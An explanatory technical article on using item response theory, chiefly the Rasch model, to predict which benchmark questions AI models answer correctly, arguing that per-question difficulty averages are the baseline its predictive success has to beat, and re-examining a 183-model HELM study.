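# Question difficulty as a baseline for predicting which benchmark questions AI models answer correctly

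## Predicting which questions a model will get right

A benchmark for AI models is a fixed collection of questions with a rule for marking the answers. Developers usually report the share of questions that a model got right, but the marked answers also record which questions those were. A response model is a statistical model that uses the marked answers for some pairings of AI model and question to estimate the probability of a correct answer for other pairings. Most of the methods come from psychometrics, the study of how to measure people's abilities and attitudes with tests. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) traces the first use of these methods in language processing to a 2016 paper by John Lalor and colleagues.

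A simple response model can predict well which questions a language model will get right. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected the answers of 183 language models to 78,712 questions, hid a fifth of the answers, and fitted one of the simplest response models to the rest. When one correct and one wrong answer were drawn at random from the hidden ones, the correct answer had the higher predicted probability of being right about 83% of the time, on average across their datasets.

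Nearly every AI model gets the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. A response model that only separated easy questions from hard ones, with no information about the AI models, would therefore also place many correct answers above wrong ones. So the response model's success doesn't by itself show that it captured what each AI model can do. We also need to know how much of that success comes from information about the AI models and how much from information about the questions alone.

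### The response matrix

The answers go into a response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per question, where 1 marks a correct answer and 0 a wrong one. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, a 1 can mean that the model's answer matches the reference answer exactly. On benchmarks for agents, each row stands for an agent, which is a language model combined with a scaffold, the software through which it calls tools and acts on a computer. Each column stands for a task, such as fixing a bug in a code repository. Agents may attempt the same task several times. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of work at a computer terminal, Ge and colleagues entered a 1 if an agent succeeded in at least half of its attempts.

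*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analyses a complete matrix of results for 5,055 models on 858 questions. Other matrices are mostly empty because nobody ran most of the models on most of the questions. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) assembled 497 agents and 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, which makes about 2.6 million cells. Their whole corpus has 415,470 outcomes, so more than four in five cells must be empty.

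A toy version, with x for a missing cell:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | x |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | x | 0 |

The oldest way to score a row is to average it. Psychometricians call this classical test theory, and it goes back at least to Francis Edgeworth's work on examinations in 1888. Model A gets 3/4, model B 2/3 and model C 1/3. But B's score is inflated because B wasn't tested on question 4, which both other models got wrong. A wrong answer there would have lowered B's score to 1/2.

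Average scores compare models fairly when all the models answered the same questions. Otherwise, they mix a model's ability with the difficulty of the questions it was given. Truong and colleagues give two cases where a common set of questions is hard to arrange: hospitals that cannot share patient data with each other, and security testers who adjust their attacks to the model they are testing.

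### The Rasch model and two extensions

Latent-trait models, the family that psychometricians call item response theory (IRT; an "item" is a question), deal with this by giving each question a number of its own. In the simplest of them, the Rasch model, every AI model has an ability θ and every question has a difficulty z. Nobody observes either number directly. The probability of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

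p = σ(θ − z), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, p is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 when ability is one unit above difficulty and 0.88 when it is two units above, and falls to 0.27 when ability is one unit below. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, about 2.7, for every model and every question.

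The Rasch model makes the strong assumption that if one question is harder than another for one AI model, it is harder for all of them. It also assumes that an AI model with a better chance than another on one question has a better chance on every question. It therefore cannot represent a case where one AI model is better at algebra and another is better at history. The interaction is the part of an AI model's success that comes from this kind of match between model and question, and the Rasch model has no term for it.

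Difficulty here only summarises how the tested models fared on a question, whatever the reason. Krsteski and Meyer point out that the fitted value can reflect how feasible the task is, how strict the marking is and how familiar the models are with the material.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination d to each question:

p = σ(d(θ − z))

When a model's ability rises from one unit below a question's difficulty to one unit above it, its chance of answering correctly rises from 0.12 to 0.88 if d is 2, but only from 0.38 to 0.62 if d is 0.5. With the lower d, we learn much less from the answer about which model is stronger. Discrimination is sometimes low because the question is flawed. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) found that many of their low-discrimination questions had wrong labels in the answer key.

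The three-parameter model adds a guessing parameter g, a floor under the curve:

p = g + (1 − g)σ(d(θ − z))

A model that can only guess on a four-option question will still be right about a quarter of the time, but the Rasch model's predicted chance approaches zero as questions get harder. With g at 0.25 and d at 1, a model whose ability is three units below the question's difficulty has a 0.29 chance of answering correctly, compared with 0.05 under the Rasch model.

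The effect of the guessing floor depends on the question format. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted all three forms to results from about a hundred language models on translated benchmarks, and used each form to pick the most informative half of the questions. On open-ended mathematics, the two- and three-parameter forms picked nearly the same half. The median overlap was 0.92, on a scale where 1 means identical and two random halves would score about 0.33. On multiple-choice questions, the overlap was 0.59. They suggest that guessing rates on the open-ended problems may be close to zero, so the third parameter would have little effect.

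The same experiment suggests that difficulty estimates are more trustworthy than discrimination estimates, because they were more consistent across translations. In the two-parameter fits to the mathematics benchmark, agreement among the 11 language versions about which questions rank highest (0 for chance, 1 for identical rankings) was 0.53 for difficulty and only 0.19 for discrimination.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

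Question difficulty and model ability both have to be estimated from the same matrix, which looks circular. Judging how hard a question is requires knowing how able the models that failed it were, which in turn requires knowing how hard their questions were.

The solution is to fit every θ and z at once. A computer starts with trial values, which imply a probability p for each filled cell. It adds up log p over the cells that hold a 1 and log(1 − p) over the cells that hold a 0, skipping missing cells. This total, the log-likelihood, is higher when the trial values fit the answers better, so the computer adjusts the values until the total stops rising.

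With the best-fitting values of the Rasch model, an AI model's predicted probabilities of answering correctly, summed over the questions it attempted, equal the number it got right. Suppose a model attempts two questions, of difficulty 0 and 2, and gets one right. Its ability must be 1, because σ(1) + σ(−1) = 0.73 + 0.27 = 1. Another model that gets one right out of two questions, of difficulty 2 and 4, has an ability of 3. Both models average 50 per cent, but the fit gives them different abilities because other models' answers have already fixed the difficulties.

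Estimating abilities and difficulties raises two practical problems. First, adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no probability, so the scale needs a fixed reference point. Krsteski and Meyer centre the abilities at zero. Second, question 1 in the toy matrix, which every model answered correctly, has no best-fitting difficulty, because lowering z always improves the fit. Truong and colleagues chose their hidden cells so that no row or column of the remaining matrix was all 1s or all 0s. A prior, which is an assumption made in advance that extreme values are unlikely, also keeps such estimates finite.

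Researchers use different methods to estimate the values. Expectation-maximisation, which Truong and colleagues describe as the popular choice, averages over each model's possible abilities given the current difficulties, chooses new difficulties that make the observed answers most likely, and repeats. Hofmann and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slower simulation that draws many plausible sets of values. Ge and colleagues use variational inference, which approximates the range of plausible values with simple distributions. The choice of method can affect the estimates. Dhar and colleagues kept variational inference for the Rasch model but dropped it for the two larger forms, where they found that the prior outweighed the data.

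Once the question parameters have been estimated, scoring a new model takes little work. Hofmann and colleagues hold each question's difficulty and discrimination fixed and search for the single ability value that best fits the new model's answers.

### Measuring the predictions

Suppose a response model assigned probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 to two answers that turned out correct, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two that turned out wrong. There are four ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answer has the higher probability in three of these pairs (0.9 against 0.6, 0.9 against 0.2, and 0.4 against 0.2) and the lower in one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 3/4, or 0.75.

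AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Ge and colleagues prefer AUC to accuracy because it needs no cut-off between "will succeed" and "will fail" and remains informative when one outcome is much more common than the other.

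AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all four probabilities in the example leaves AUC at 0.75, even though the response model then gives the two correct answers chances of only 0.45 and 0.2. Two other measures also depend on the values of the probabilities, and lower is better for both.

Log loss is the average over all answers of −log p for each correct answer and −log(1 − p) for each wrong one, which equals the negative log-likelihood divided by the number of answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, 0 or 1. The original four predictions have a log loss of 0.54 and a Brier score of 0.19. Halving the predictions raises these to 0.72 and 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.69 and 0.25 from predicting 0.5 every time, so a respectable AUC doesn't guarantee usable probabilities.

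Medical prediction studies commonly report AUC and the Brier score together, according to *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026). Ge and colleagues follow Truong and colleagues in using AUC as the main measure. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) reports log loss for a related experiment, in which one language model wrote a tree-structured expression and another had to recover its structure. A Rasch-type model with terms for only the two language models had a log loss of 0.44, and adding a difficulty term for each expression reduced it to 0.38.

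### Four ways to hold answers back

A fair test uses answers that were held out when fitting the response model. Researchers can choose those answers in four ways, and the choice determines which of three simple averages are available for comparison: the mean of the whole matrix, the per-model mean and the per-question mean.

| Held out | What remains for fitting | Averages that exist |
|---|---|---|
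| Single cells | The same model on other questions, and other models on the same question | Global, per-model, per-question |
| Whole questions | The same models on other questions | Global, per-model |
| Whole models | Other models on the same questions | Global, per-question |
| Whole benchmarks | The same models on other benchmarks | Global and per-model, both from the other benchmarks |

The 83-in-100 result of Truong and colleagues comes from predicting single cells, the easiest of the four settings, because the response model was fitted to other answers from the same model and other answers to the same question. Ge and colleagues tested all four settings. Their baseline was each agent's own success rate for held-out tasks, each task's success rate for held-out agents, and the success rate of the agent's language model, ignoring the scaffold, for held-out benchmarks. For single cells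 they compared their method with an ordinary latent-trait model instead of an average, so their results don't show how well the per-question mean alone would have predicted those cells.

The Rasch model has the same gaps as the table. It has no fitted z for a question that no model has answered and no fitted θ for a model that has answered no questions, so any prediction must get the missing number from somewhere else, such as the text of the question. Ge and colleagues tested held-out agents whose language model and scaffold each appeared in the fitting data, but not together, and estimated each agent's ability by adding the two contributions. As a ceiling, they also report an oracle, a latent-trait model fitted on all the data, including the hidden answers.

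Different users of these predictions need different rows of the table. Designers of shorter tests have a new model and an old set of questions, and they want to skip the questions whose outcome they can already predict. Hofmann and colleagues got more valid and less noisy scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, with a fiftieth of the questions. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found that roughly ten well-chosen questions were enough for several safety benchmarks, a reduction of 97 to 99 per cent. Benchmark builders have known models and draft questions that no model has tried. Trying them is expensive. Ge and colleagues cite an average of $350 to $500 for running one agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Other people are choosing between two models with the same average score and want to know which will do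 better on their own kind of work. The Rasch model cannot help them much, because it gives two models of equal ability the same probability on every question. Any predicted difference between the two has to come from the interaction between model and question.

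## Three simple averages and what each can predict

The simplest response models are averages of the filled cells. The global mean doesn't take into account which AI model is answering or which question it is answering. The per-model mean takes into account only the model, and the per-question mean only the question. Truong and colleagues calculated all three on their language-model data to see where the Rasch model's predictive power came from.

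In an invented example where the Rasch model holds exactly, model A has an ability of +0.5 and model B has an ability of −0.5. Each answers a large number of easy questions, of difficulty −2, and equally many hard ones, of difficulty +2. A's chance of answering an easy question correctly is σ(0.5 + 2) = σ(2.5) = 0.92, and the other three chances follow in the same way. The averages in the table come from these chances. For instance, A's mean is (0.92 + 0.18)/2 = 0.55, and the mean for an easy question is (0.92 + 0.82)/2 = 0.87.

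| Model and question | Global mean | Per-model mean | Per-question mean | Rasch model (true chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, easy | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| B, easy | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| A, hard | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| B, hard | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Expected AUC | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The AUCs in the bottom row depend on where the correct and wrong answers come from. The four chances add up to 2, so half of all answers are correct. A's easy questions account for 0.92/2 = 46 per cent of the correct answers, B's easy questions 41 per cent, A's hard questions 9 per cent and B's hard questions 4 per cent. The same four groups account for 4, 9, 41 and 46 per cent of the wrong answers, respectively.

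### The global mean

The global mean is the fraction of training answers that are correct. It gives every answer the same prediction, so every pair of a correct and a wrong answer ties. AUC counts a tie as half, so the global mean's AUC is 0.5 for any benchmark and any set of models.

The global mean can look much stronger on other measures. In *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues studied answers to SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Someone who predicted "correct" for every answer would have been right 80.4 per cent of the time.

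The AUC of 0.5 also depends on using a single mean for all the data. If a researcher calculates a separate mean for each benchmark and then pools the predictions, answers from an easy benchmark get higher predictions than answers from a hard one. The AUC can then rise above 0.5 because the predictions contain some information about difficulty.

### The per-model mean

The per-model mean is R/n, where R is the number of training questions a model got right and n is the number it attempted. It separates strong models from weak ones, but it gives a model the same chance of success on every question, whether the other models all solved it or all failed it.

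In the example, A gave 55 per cent of the correct answers (46 + 9) and 45 per cent of the wrong ones (4 + 41). The per-model mean ranks a pair correctly when the correct answer is A's and the wrong one is B's, which happens in 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30 of all pairs. In another 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.50 of pairs, both answers come from the same model, so they tie. The AUC is 0.30 plus half of 0.50, or 0.55.

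The per-model mean is also the right baseline for methods that predict question difficulty from the text and take the models' abilities as known. Krsteski and Meyer write the AUC of such a method as the probability that ability minus predicted difficulty is larger for a successful attempt (θ − z) than for an unsuccessful one (θ′ − z′). If the method predicts the same difficulty for every question, z and z′ cancel, and the AUC is the probability that the agent that succeeded has a higher ability than the agent that failed. This is usually above 0.5, so an AUC well above 0.5 doesn't show that the predicted difficulties are useful.

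*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer version of this average. It covers 65 language models and 109,564 questions, and calculates each model's average separately within each of 163 groups of questions. A model's average will be lower in a hard group than in an easy one, so this version also contains some information about difficulty, and its predictive success can't be attributed to ability alone.

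### The per-question mean

The per-question mean is C/k, where C is the number of training models that got a question right and k is the number that attempted it. It separates easy questions from hard ones, but it cannot rank models because it gives every model the same predicted chance of answering a given question correctly.

In the example, 87 per cent of the correct answers (46 + 41) and 13 per cent of the wrong ones (4 + 9) are on easy questions. Among pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct answer is on an easy question and the wrong one on a hard question in 0.87 × 0.87 = 0.76 of pairs. Both answers are on questions of the same difficulty in 2 × 0.87 × 0.13 = 0.23 of pairs, which are ties. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.76 plus half of 0.23, or 0.87.

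Teachers and test designers measured a question's difficulty by the proportion of correct answers long before latent-trait models existed, and this proportion usually agrees closely with the difficulty those models estimate. *Deep-IRT* (2019), a study of students' answers, reports a correlation of 0.96 between the two, using the share of students who answered a question correctly at their first attempt.

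They are not quite the same, though. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), and under the Rasch model they equal θ − z. A model of ability 0 would have log-odds of 2 on the easy questions, but the mean over the models on those questions is 0.87, which gives log-odds of only 1.9. Averaging over models of different ability pulls the mean towards one half, and the pull is stronger when the abilities are further apart.

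These averages treat questions and models the same way. If the two abilities were +2 and −2 and the two difficulties −0.5 and +0.5, the per-model mean would have an AUC of 0.87 and the per-question mean 0.55. The original example has a wider spread in difficulty than in ability because that is closer to what Truong and colleagues found on their benchmarks.

### Why the gains do not add up

The Rasch model puts the four kinds of answer in the order of the table, from A on easy questions down to B on hard ones. A correct answer of the top kind has a higher prediction than 96 per cent of the wrong answers and ties with the other 4 per cent, which makes its chance of winning a comparison 0.98. The same calculation gives 0.92 for B on easy questions, 0.67 for A on hard questions and 0.23 for B on hard questions. Weighting these by the shares of correct answers gives the AUC:

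0.46 × 0.98 + 0.41 × 0.92 + 0.09 × 0.67 + 0.04 × 0.23 = 0.90

Predicting from the true chances scores 0.90, so no response model could be expected to do better on these data. The remaining error is due to luck, because B sometimes gets a hard question right and A sometimes gets an easy one wrong.

The gains in the bottom row of the table are not additive. The per-model mean gains 0.05 over chance and the per-question mean gains 0.37, which sum to 0.42, but the Rasch model uses both ability and difficulty and gains only 0.40. The gain from each also depends on which we add first. Difficulty adds 0.37 if it comes first and 0.34 after ability, while ability adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.03 after difficulty.

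The gains overlap because AUC measures the share of pairs ranked correctly, and each pair counts only once. Once the predictions include difficulty, adding ability can help a lot only with the 23 per cent of pairs that the per-question mean left tied. So a statement such as "difficulty provides 90 per cent of the predictive power" has no definite meaning if it is based on differences in AUC. It is safer to report the AUC of each average and of the full response model, and to state the order in which they were added when reporting how much one improves on another.

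An AUC also depends on the mix of question difficulties, even when the models' abilities stay the same. If the same two models answer only questions of difficulty 0, the per-model mean's AUC rises from 0.55 to 0.62.

### Adding the two effects together

A fourth baseline uses both averages. It starts from the global mean, adds the amount by which the model's mean differs from it, and then adds the amount by which the question's mean differs from it:

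prediction = global mean + model effect + question effect

For A on an easy question, this gives 0.50 + 0.05 + 0.37 = 0.92, the true chance. The other three predictions are also exact, so the AUC is the same as the Rasch model's. Ekstrand, Riedl and Konstan (2011), in *Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, list this sum after the three plain averages as a standard baseline for predicting what people will like. They set the effect to zero for a person or item without ratings. With the same rule in a response matrix, the sum becomes the per-question mean for a new model and the per-model mean for a new question.

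The additive baseline fits the example perfectly only because the example's numbers are symmetrical. Suppose the benchmark also has equally many questions of medium difficulty, at 0. A's chance of answering one of these correctly is 0.62 and B's is 0.38, a gap of 0.24, while the gap on both the easy and the hard questions is only 0.11. The additive baseline has to use the average gap, 0.15, for all three. It can also predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. If the global mean is 0.5, a model with a mean of 0.9 gets a prediction of 1.3 on a question with a mean of 0.9.

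The Rasch model solves both problems by doing the addition in log-odds:

log(p/(1 − p)) = θ − z

The right-hand side is a model effect plus a question effect, with the sign of the difficulty reversed, so the Rasch model is a logistic regression with one coefficient for each AI model and one for each question. The probability p always stays between 0 and 1, and a one-unit difference in ability changes it a lot on a question near the AI model's level but very little on one that is far too easy or too hard. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) relates the Rasch model to the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the strength of competitors from the results of paired contests. A response matrix is like a tournament in which AI models play only against questions.

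Rodriguez and colleagues compared logistic regression with latent-trait models on SQuAD 2.0. They had about 1.9 million answers, from 161 models to 11,873 questions, and held out a tenth of them. Every latent-trait model had a higher AUC than the best logistic regression. One regression used the identities of the model and the question, which gives it the same formula as the Rasch model, one of the latent-trait models. The Rasch model's higher AUC presumably comes from how the researchers fitted the parameters. When they gave the regression only one kind of information, the identity of the question predicted more than the identity of the model.

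### What the Rasch model takes from the matrix

The Rasch model looks more sophisticated than a pair of averages, but on a complete matrix it uses exactly the same information. Let Y be the entry in a cell, 1 or 0. That cell adds Y(θ − z) − log(1 + e^(θ − z)) to the log-likelihood. Summing over all the cells gives

log-likelihood = Σ Rθ − Σ Cz − Σ log(1 + e^(θ − z))

where the first sum runs over models, the second over questions and the third over cells. The answers appear only in R, the number of questions that each model got right, and C, the number of models that got each question right. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Significance Tests* (2023) states the same result in the language of statistics: the row and column totals are sufficient for the Rasch model. Once we have the totals, the individual answers can't change the estimates.

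The smallest example has two models, A and B, and two questions. In one matrix, A solves only question 1 and B solves only question 2. In the other, they swap questions. Every row and column total is 1 in both matrices, so the Rasch model fits them identically and gives every answer a 0.5 probability of being correct. The two models appear to have opposite strengths in each matrix, but the totals don't capture this interaction.

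*Markov Chain Monte Carlo Significance Tests* uses this property to check whether the Rasch model fits. If the model fits, every matrix with the observed row and column totals is equally likely, so one can generate many such matrices and see whether the real one is unusual among them. One application tests how much the fit improves when men and women get separate Rasch models, and finds strong evidence against a single model for both.

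When cells are missing, the third sum covers only the filled ones, so the estimates also depend on which questions each model attempted. An additive baseline can also account for this if it estimates all the effects together, as Koren and Bell do for film ratings with least squares in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*. They describe an easier but somewhat less accurate method that calculates the film effects first and then the user effects from what is left over.

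The two-parameter model weights each correct answer by the question's discrimination, so two AI models with the same number of correct answers to the same questions can get different ability estimates.

### Calculating the averages properly

An average used to predict an answer must exclude that answer. Suppose two models answer every question by tossing a coin, so the AUC should be 0.5. If the per-question mean includes the answer being predicted, a correct answer gets a prediction of 1 or 0.5 and a wrong one gets 0.5 or 0. Over many questions, this gives an AUC of 0.875. With ten models the AUC would still be 0.68, and with a hundred it would be 0.56.

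Leaving out only the answer under test, and recalculating the mean for each cell, causes the opposite error. Removing a correct answer slightly lowers the mean of the rest, and removing a wrong answer slightly raises it. A global mean calculated this way gives every correct answer a lower prediction than every wrong one, so its AUC is exactly 0. In the example, the AUC of the per-model mean would drop from 0.55 to about 0.3, because all the pairs that used to tie would now be ranked in the wrong order. The remedy is to set aside a whole block of test answers and calculate each mean once from the remaining answers, as Truong and colleagues did.

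Krumdick and colleagues describe a related problem in work on shortening benchmarks. Researchers often test a short version by how well it predicts a model's score on the full benchmark, which includes the questions in the short version. Any method therefore looks perfect once it uses all the questions. Krumdick and colleagues instead hold out 128 questions in each group and never give the response model the tested models' answers to them.

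Averages of only a few answers need a correction too. A question that three models out of three got right is probably not one that every model gets right. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Evaluation Framework for Benchmark and Model Diagnosis in Knowledge Tracing*, who predict students' answers, use

(C + α × global mean) / (k + α)

with α = 20. This treats each question as if it had 20 extra answers at the average success rate. With a global mean of 0.5, three correct answers out of three give 0.57, while 300 out of 300 give 0.97. A question without any answers gets the global mean.

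*Improved Neighborhood-based Collaborative Filtering* (Bell and Koren, 2007) explains why this works. If the true effects vary around a common value and each observed average has random error, the best estimate is a weighted average of the observed average and the common value, with more weight on the observed average when it is based on more answers. Bell and Koren chose α by testing different values on held-out data. Koren and Bell give typical values of α as 25 for films and 10 for users.

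This correction affects AUC only when some questions have more answers than others. On a complete matrix, it moves every per-question mean towards the global mean by the same proportion, so the order stays the same. It does change log loss, sometimes by a lot. If 20 training models all pass a question, its plain mean is 1, and a single failure on that question in the test data makes the log loss infinite. The corrected mean is 0.75, which keeps the loss finite.

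Questions that all the models pass or fail have no finite Rasch difficulty. *TopicResponse* (2016) reports that some programs delete these questions and others adjust the estimate with a small constant. Deleting them skews a comparison of averages, because the per-question mean predicts best on these questions and a model's ability makes no difference. Truong and colleagues removed these questions from their data, so their figures, if anything, understate how well difficulty predicts answers on the full benchmarks.

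Removing such questions doesn't guarantee that the Rasch model has a single best-fitting set of values. If one group of models answered one set of questions and another group answered a separate set, the matrix doesn't determine how the two groups' abilities compare. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* credits Fischer (1974) and Haberman (1977) with working out exactly when a single best-fitting set of values exists.

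### Earlier uses with film ratings and students

Recommender systems use the same kind of table, with people as rows, films as columns and most cells empty. Bell and Koren predicted Netflix ratings from one to five stars, adding effects one at a time and measuring error as the square root of the average squared error. Predicting the overall mean for every rating gave an error of 1.130 stars. Adding an effect for each film reduced it to 1.053, and then adding an effect for each user reduced it to 0.984. Eight further effects, such as changes in a user's ratings over time, reduced it by only another 0.018. The film and user effects were of similar size in these data. Koren and Bell recommend modelling both carefully first, because only the variation these effects leave unexplained can show how a particular person's taste matches a particular film.

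Research on predicting students' answers uses the same two quantities, but it has to update its estimate of a student's ability as the answers come in. *Back to the Basics* (2016) estimates the questions' difficulties from one group of students and keeps them fixed. For each new student, it re-estimates ability from all the earlier answers before predicting the next one. Jiang and colleagues use a simpler rule, which adds a running ability estimate to the log-odds of the corrected per-question mean. The ability estimate starts at 0 and changes after every answer. If a student fails a first question with a mean of 0.80, the rule lowers the ability estimate from 0 to −0.69, and the predicted probability of a correct answer to the next question with the same mean is 0.67.

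On both main datasets, this rule had a lower log loss than a general-purpose method that predicts each answer from the last few questions and answers (0.565 against 0.610, and 0.485 against 0.502). A neural network with access to each student's history still did better. On the answers the simple rule was least certain about, the network was more accurate by 4 percentage points on one dataset and 8 on the other, so the students' histories contained useful information beyond one ability and one difficulty.

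## The comparison on 22 language benchmarks

Truong and colleagues compared the three averages with two versions of the Rasch model, using the answers of 183 AI models. The answers came from five leaderboards built with HELM, an open-source framework from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). According to CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the framework puts benchmarks into a standard format and lets researchers access models from different developers through a single interface.

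### The answers

The five leaderboards (Classic, Lite, AIR-Bench, Thai Exam and MMLU) supplied 22 datasets with 78,712 questions between them. The datasets differ a great deal in size and in what an AI model has to do, as these seven show:

| Dataset | What the AI model has to do | AI models | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Judge whether an online comment is toxic | 67 | 29,407 |
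| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 79 | 13,223 |
| WikiFact | Complete a factual statement | 67 | 5,511 |
| AIR-Bench | Decline harmful requests | 41 | 4,985 |
| GSM8K | Solve grade-school mathematics problems | 90 | 997 |
| Thai Exam | Answer questions from Thai school and professional exams | 40 | 557 |
| MATH | Solve competition mathematics problems | 91 | 436 |

Civil Comments accounts for 37 per cent of the questions. On AIR-Bench, a 1 in the response matrix means that the AI model refused, so a "difficult" question there is a harmful request that many models carry out. A response model that gives each AI model a single ability value has to use that value for refusing harmful requests, doing arithmetic and spotting toxic comments.

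Each dataset has answers from only 40 to 91 of the 183 models. If every model answered all the questions in its datasets, there would be about 5.4 million answers, filling 37 per cent of the matrix's 14.4 million cells. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ReEval*, the web page for the released matrix, also reports that 37 per cent of the cells are filled.

The AI models range from GPT-3-era systems such as OpenAI's ada to o3-mini, released in January 2025. Among them, Llama 3.1 405B took about 20,000 times as much computation to train as Pythia 1B. This wide range should, if anything, help the per-model mean. But eight of the models are versions of Google's Gemini 1.5, so when one of these is tested, the per-question mean may already include answers from its near-copies. That probably helps the per-question mean a little.

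The data include no models released after January 2025, and HELM went into maintenance mode in June 2026. The results therefore describe benchmarks on which many of the tested models still failed. Today's models would probably agree on many more of these questions, because nearly all of them would answer correctly.

### The preprint and an earlier version

The study's March 2025 preprint reported different totals, with 172 models and 217,268 questions. It also used 22 datasets, but included a grammar benchmark called BLiMP instead of the law-school admission questions in the final version. Many datasets in the final version are about a third of their preprint size. BBQ, a test of social bias, went from 3,000 questions to 999, GSM8K from 3,000 to 997, and a dataset on matching database entries from 4,188 to 1,396, which is exactly a third.

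These ratios suggest that the preprint counted many questions three times, even though it describes removing duplicates in the same way. Each Rasch model's AUC is still the same in both versions to two decimal places. This is expected if most of the lost questions were copies, because tripling every question leaves the proportion of correctly ranked pairs almost unchanged.

Truong and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.78 for the Rasch model in slides on a still earlier version, which used 25 datasets and 184 models. They also sorted the AI models into six groups by ability and compared each group's predicted success rate on each question with its actual one. The two differed by 26 percentage points on average. Part of that gap must be due to chance, since a group might contain only a dozen models. Truong and colleagues nevertheless concluded in the slides that the Rasch model fits the data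 well, and they reached a similar conclusion in the paper from an AUC of 0.83.

### How the filters affect the baselines

Truong and colleagues removed some questions and models before fitting anything. Their choices affect the averages in different ways.

Duplicate questions give extra weight to the kinds of questions that were copied. If a dataset contains many copies of easy questions, for example, more of the comparisons in its AUC involve an easy question. The copies don't leak hidden answers into the per-question mean, because each copy has its own column and average. So removing them could move any of the baselines slightly up or down, depending on which questions had copies.

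The researchers also removed questions that every model got right or every model got wrong, which puts the per-question mean at a disadvantage. The released matrix gives a rough idea of how many they removed, which determines the size of the effect. Stanford AIMS Lab lists 84,327 questions in the matrix, 5,615 more than the paper. One of the lab's sample questions, which asks for the author of *Mikraot Gedolot*, has a solve rate of 0 per cent, so the matrix evidently includes at least some questions that the paper's filter would remove.

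If all 5,615 extra questions were unanimous, they would make up about 7 per cent of the total. Adding the same proportion of unanimous questions to the earlier example with models A and B, half always solved and half always failed, would raise the per-question mean's AUC from 0.87 to 0.89 and leave the per-model mean's at 0.55. So the filter probably lowers the per-question mean's AUC only a little, at least if the real data resemble the example.

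Dropping questions with answers from fewer than 30 models makes the per-question mean more precise. With a fifth of the answers hidden, a question that 30 models attempted has about 24 left. If half of these are correct, the standard error of the mean is about 10 percentage points. With only five attempts, four answers would be left and the standard error would be 25 points. The Rasch model's difficulty estimates become more precise for the same reason. A similar rule removed AI models with fewer than 30 answers, but this matters less because even the smallest dataset has 395 questions.

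The researchers then hid 20 per cent of the remaining answers at random and averaged the results over ten-fold cross-validation. Ten-fold cross-validation normally hides 10 per cent of the data each time, so they presumably drew ten different sets of hidden answers.

The hiding wasn't completely random, because every question had to keep at least one correct and one wrong answer in the training data. If only one of 67 models solved a question, random hiding would remove that correct answer one time in five, and the per-question mean would then predict 0 for it. By preventing this kind of error, the rule gives a small advantage to the per-question mean and both Rasch models, which partly offsets the loss of the unanimous questions.

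### The five response models

The paper's text gives exact AUCs only for the two Rasch models. The results for the three averages appear in a chart.

| Response model | Numbers estimated from the training answers | Average test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Global mean | One overall average | 0.5, by definition |
| Per-model mean | One average per AI model | Chart only |
| Per-question mean | One average per question | Chart only |
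| Rasch, one ability per AI model | 183 abilities and 78,712 difficulties | 0.83 |
| Rasch, one ability per AI model and dataset | 1,538 abilities and 78,712 difficulties | 0.87 |

The AUCs are computed within each dataset and then averaged, so no correct answer on one benchmark is compared with a wrong answer on another. This makes the test harder for the per-question mean, which has to separate easy questions from hard ones within the same benchmark. Differences between benchmarks, such as film reviews being easier to classify than competition mathematics problems are to solve, do not raise its AUC.

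The average AUC of 0.83 also doesn't show how well the Rasch model would do on any particular benchmark, because results vary between datasets. With a separate ability for each dataset, the model reached 0.93 on its best dataset, so it must have scored below its average of 0.87 on some others. The average probably gives every dataset equal weight, in which case 395 questions on filling gaps in tables count as much as the 29,407 questions of Civil Comments.

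On the answers used for fitting, the two Rasch models had AUCs of 0.85 and 0.89, only 0.02 higher than on the hidden answers. Neither seems to have overfitted much, although each estimated tens of thousands of difficulties.

Truong and colleagues took the 0.83 as a sign that a single ability explains each AI model's performance well across all the datasets. The number alone is not enough to support that conclusion, because differences in question difficulty might account for most of it. Stronger evidence would be a Rasch model that does much better than the per-question mean.

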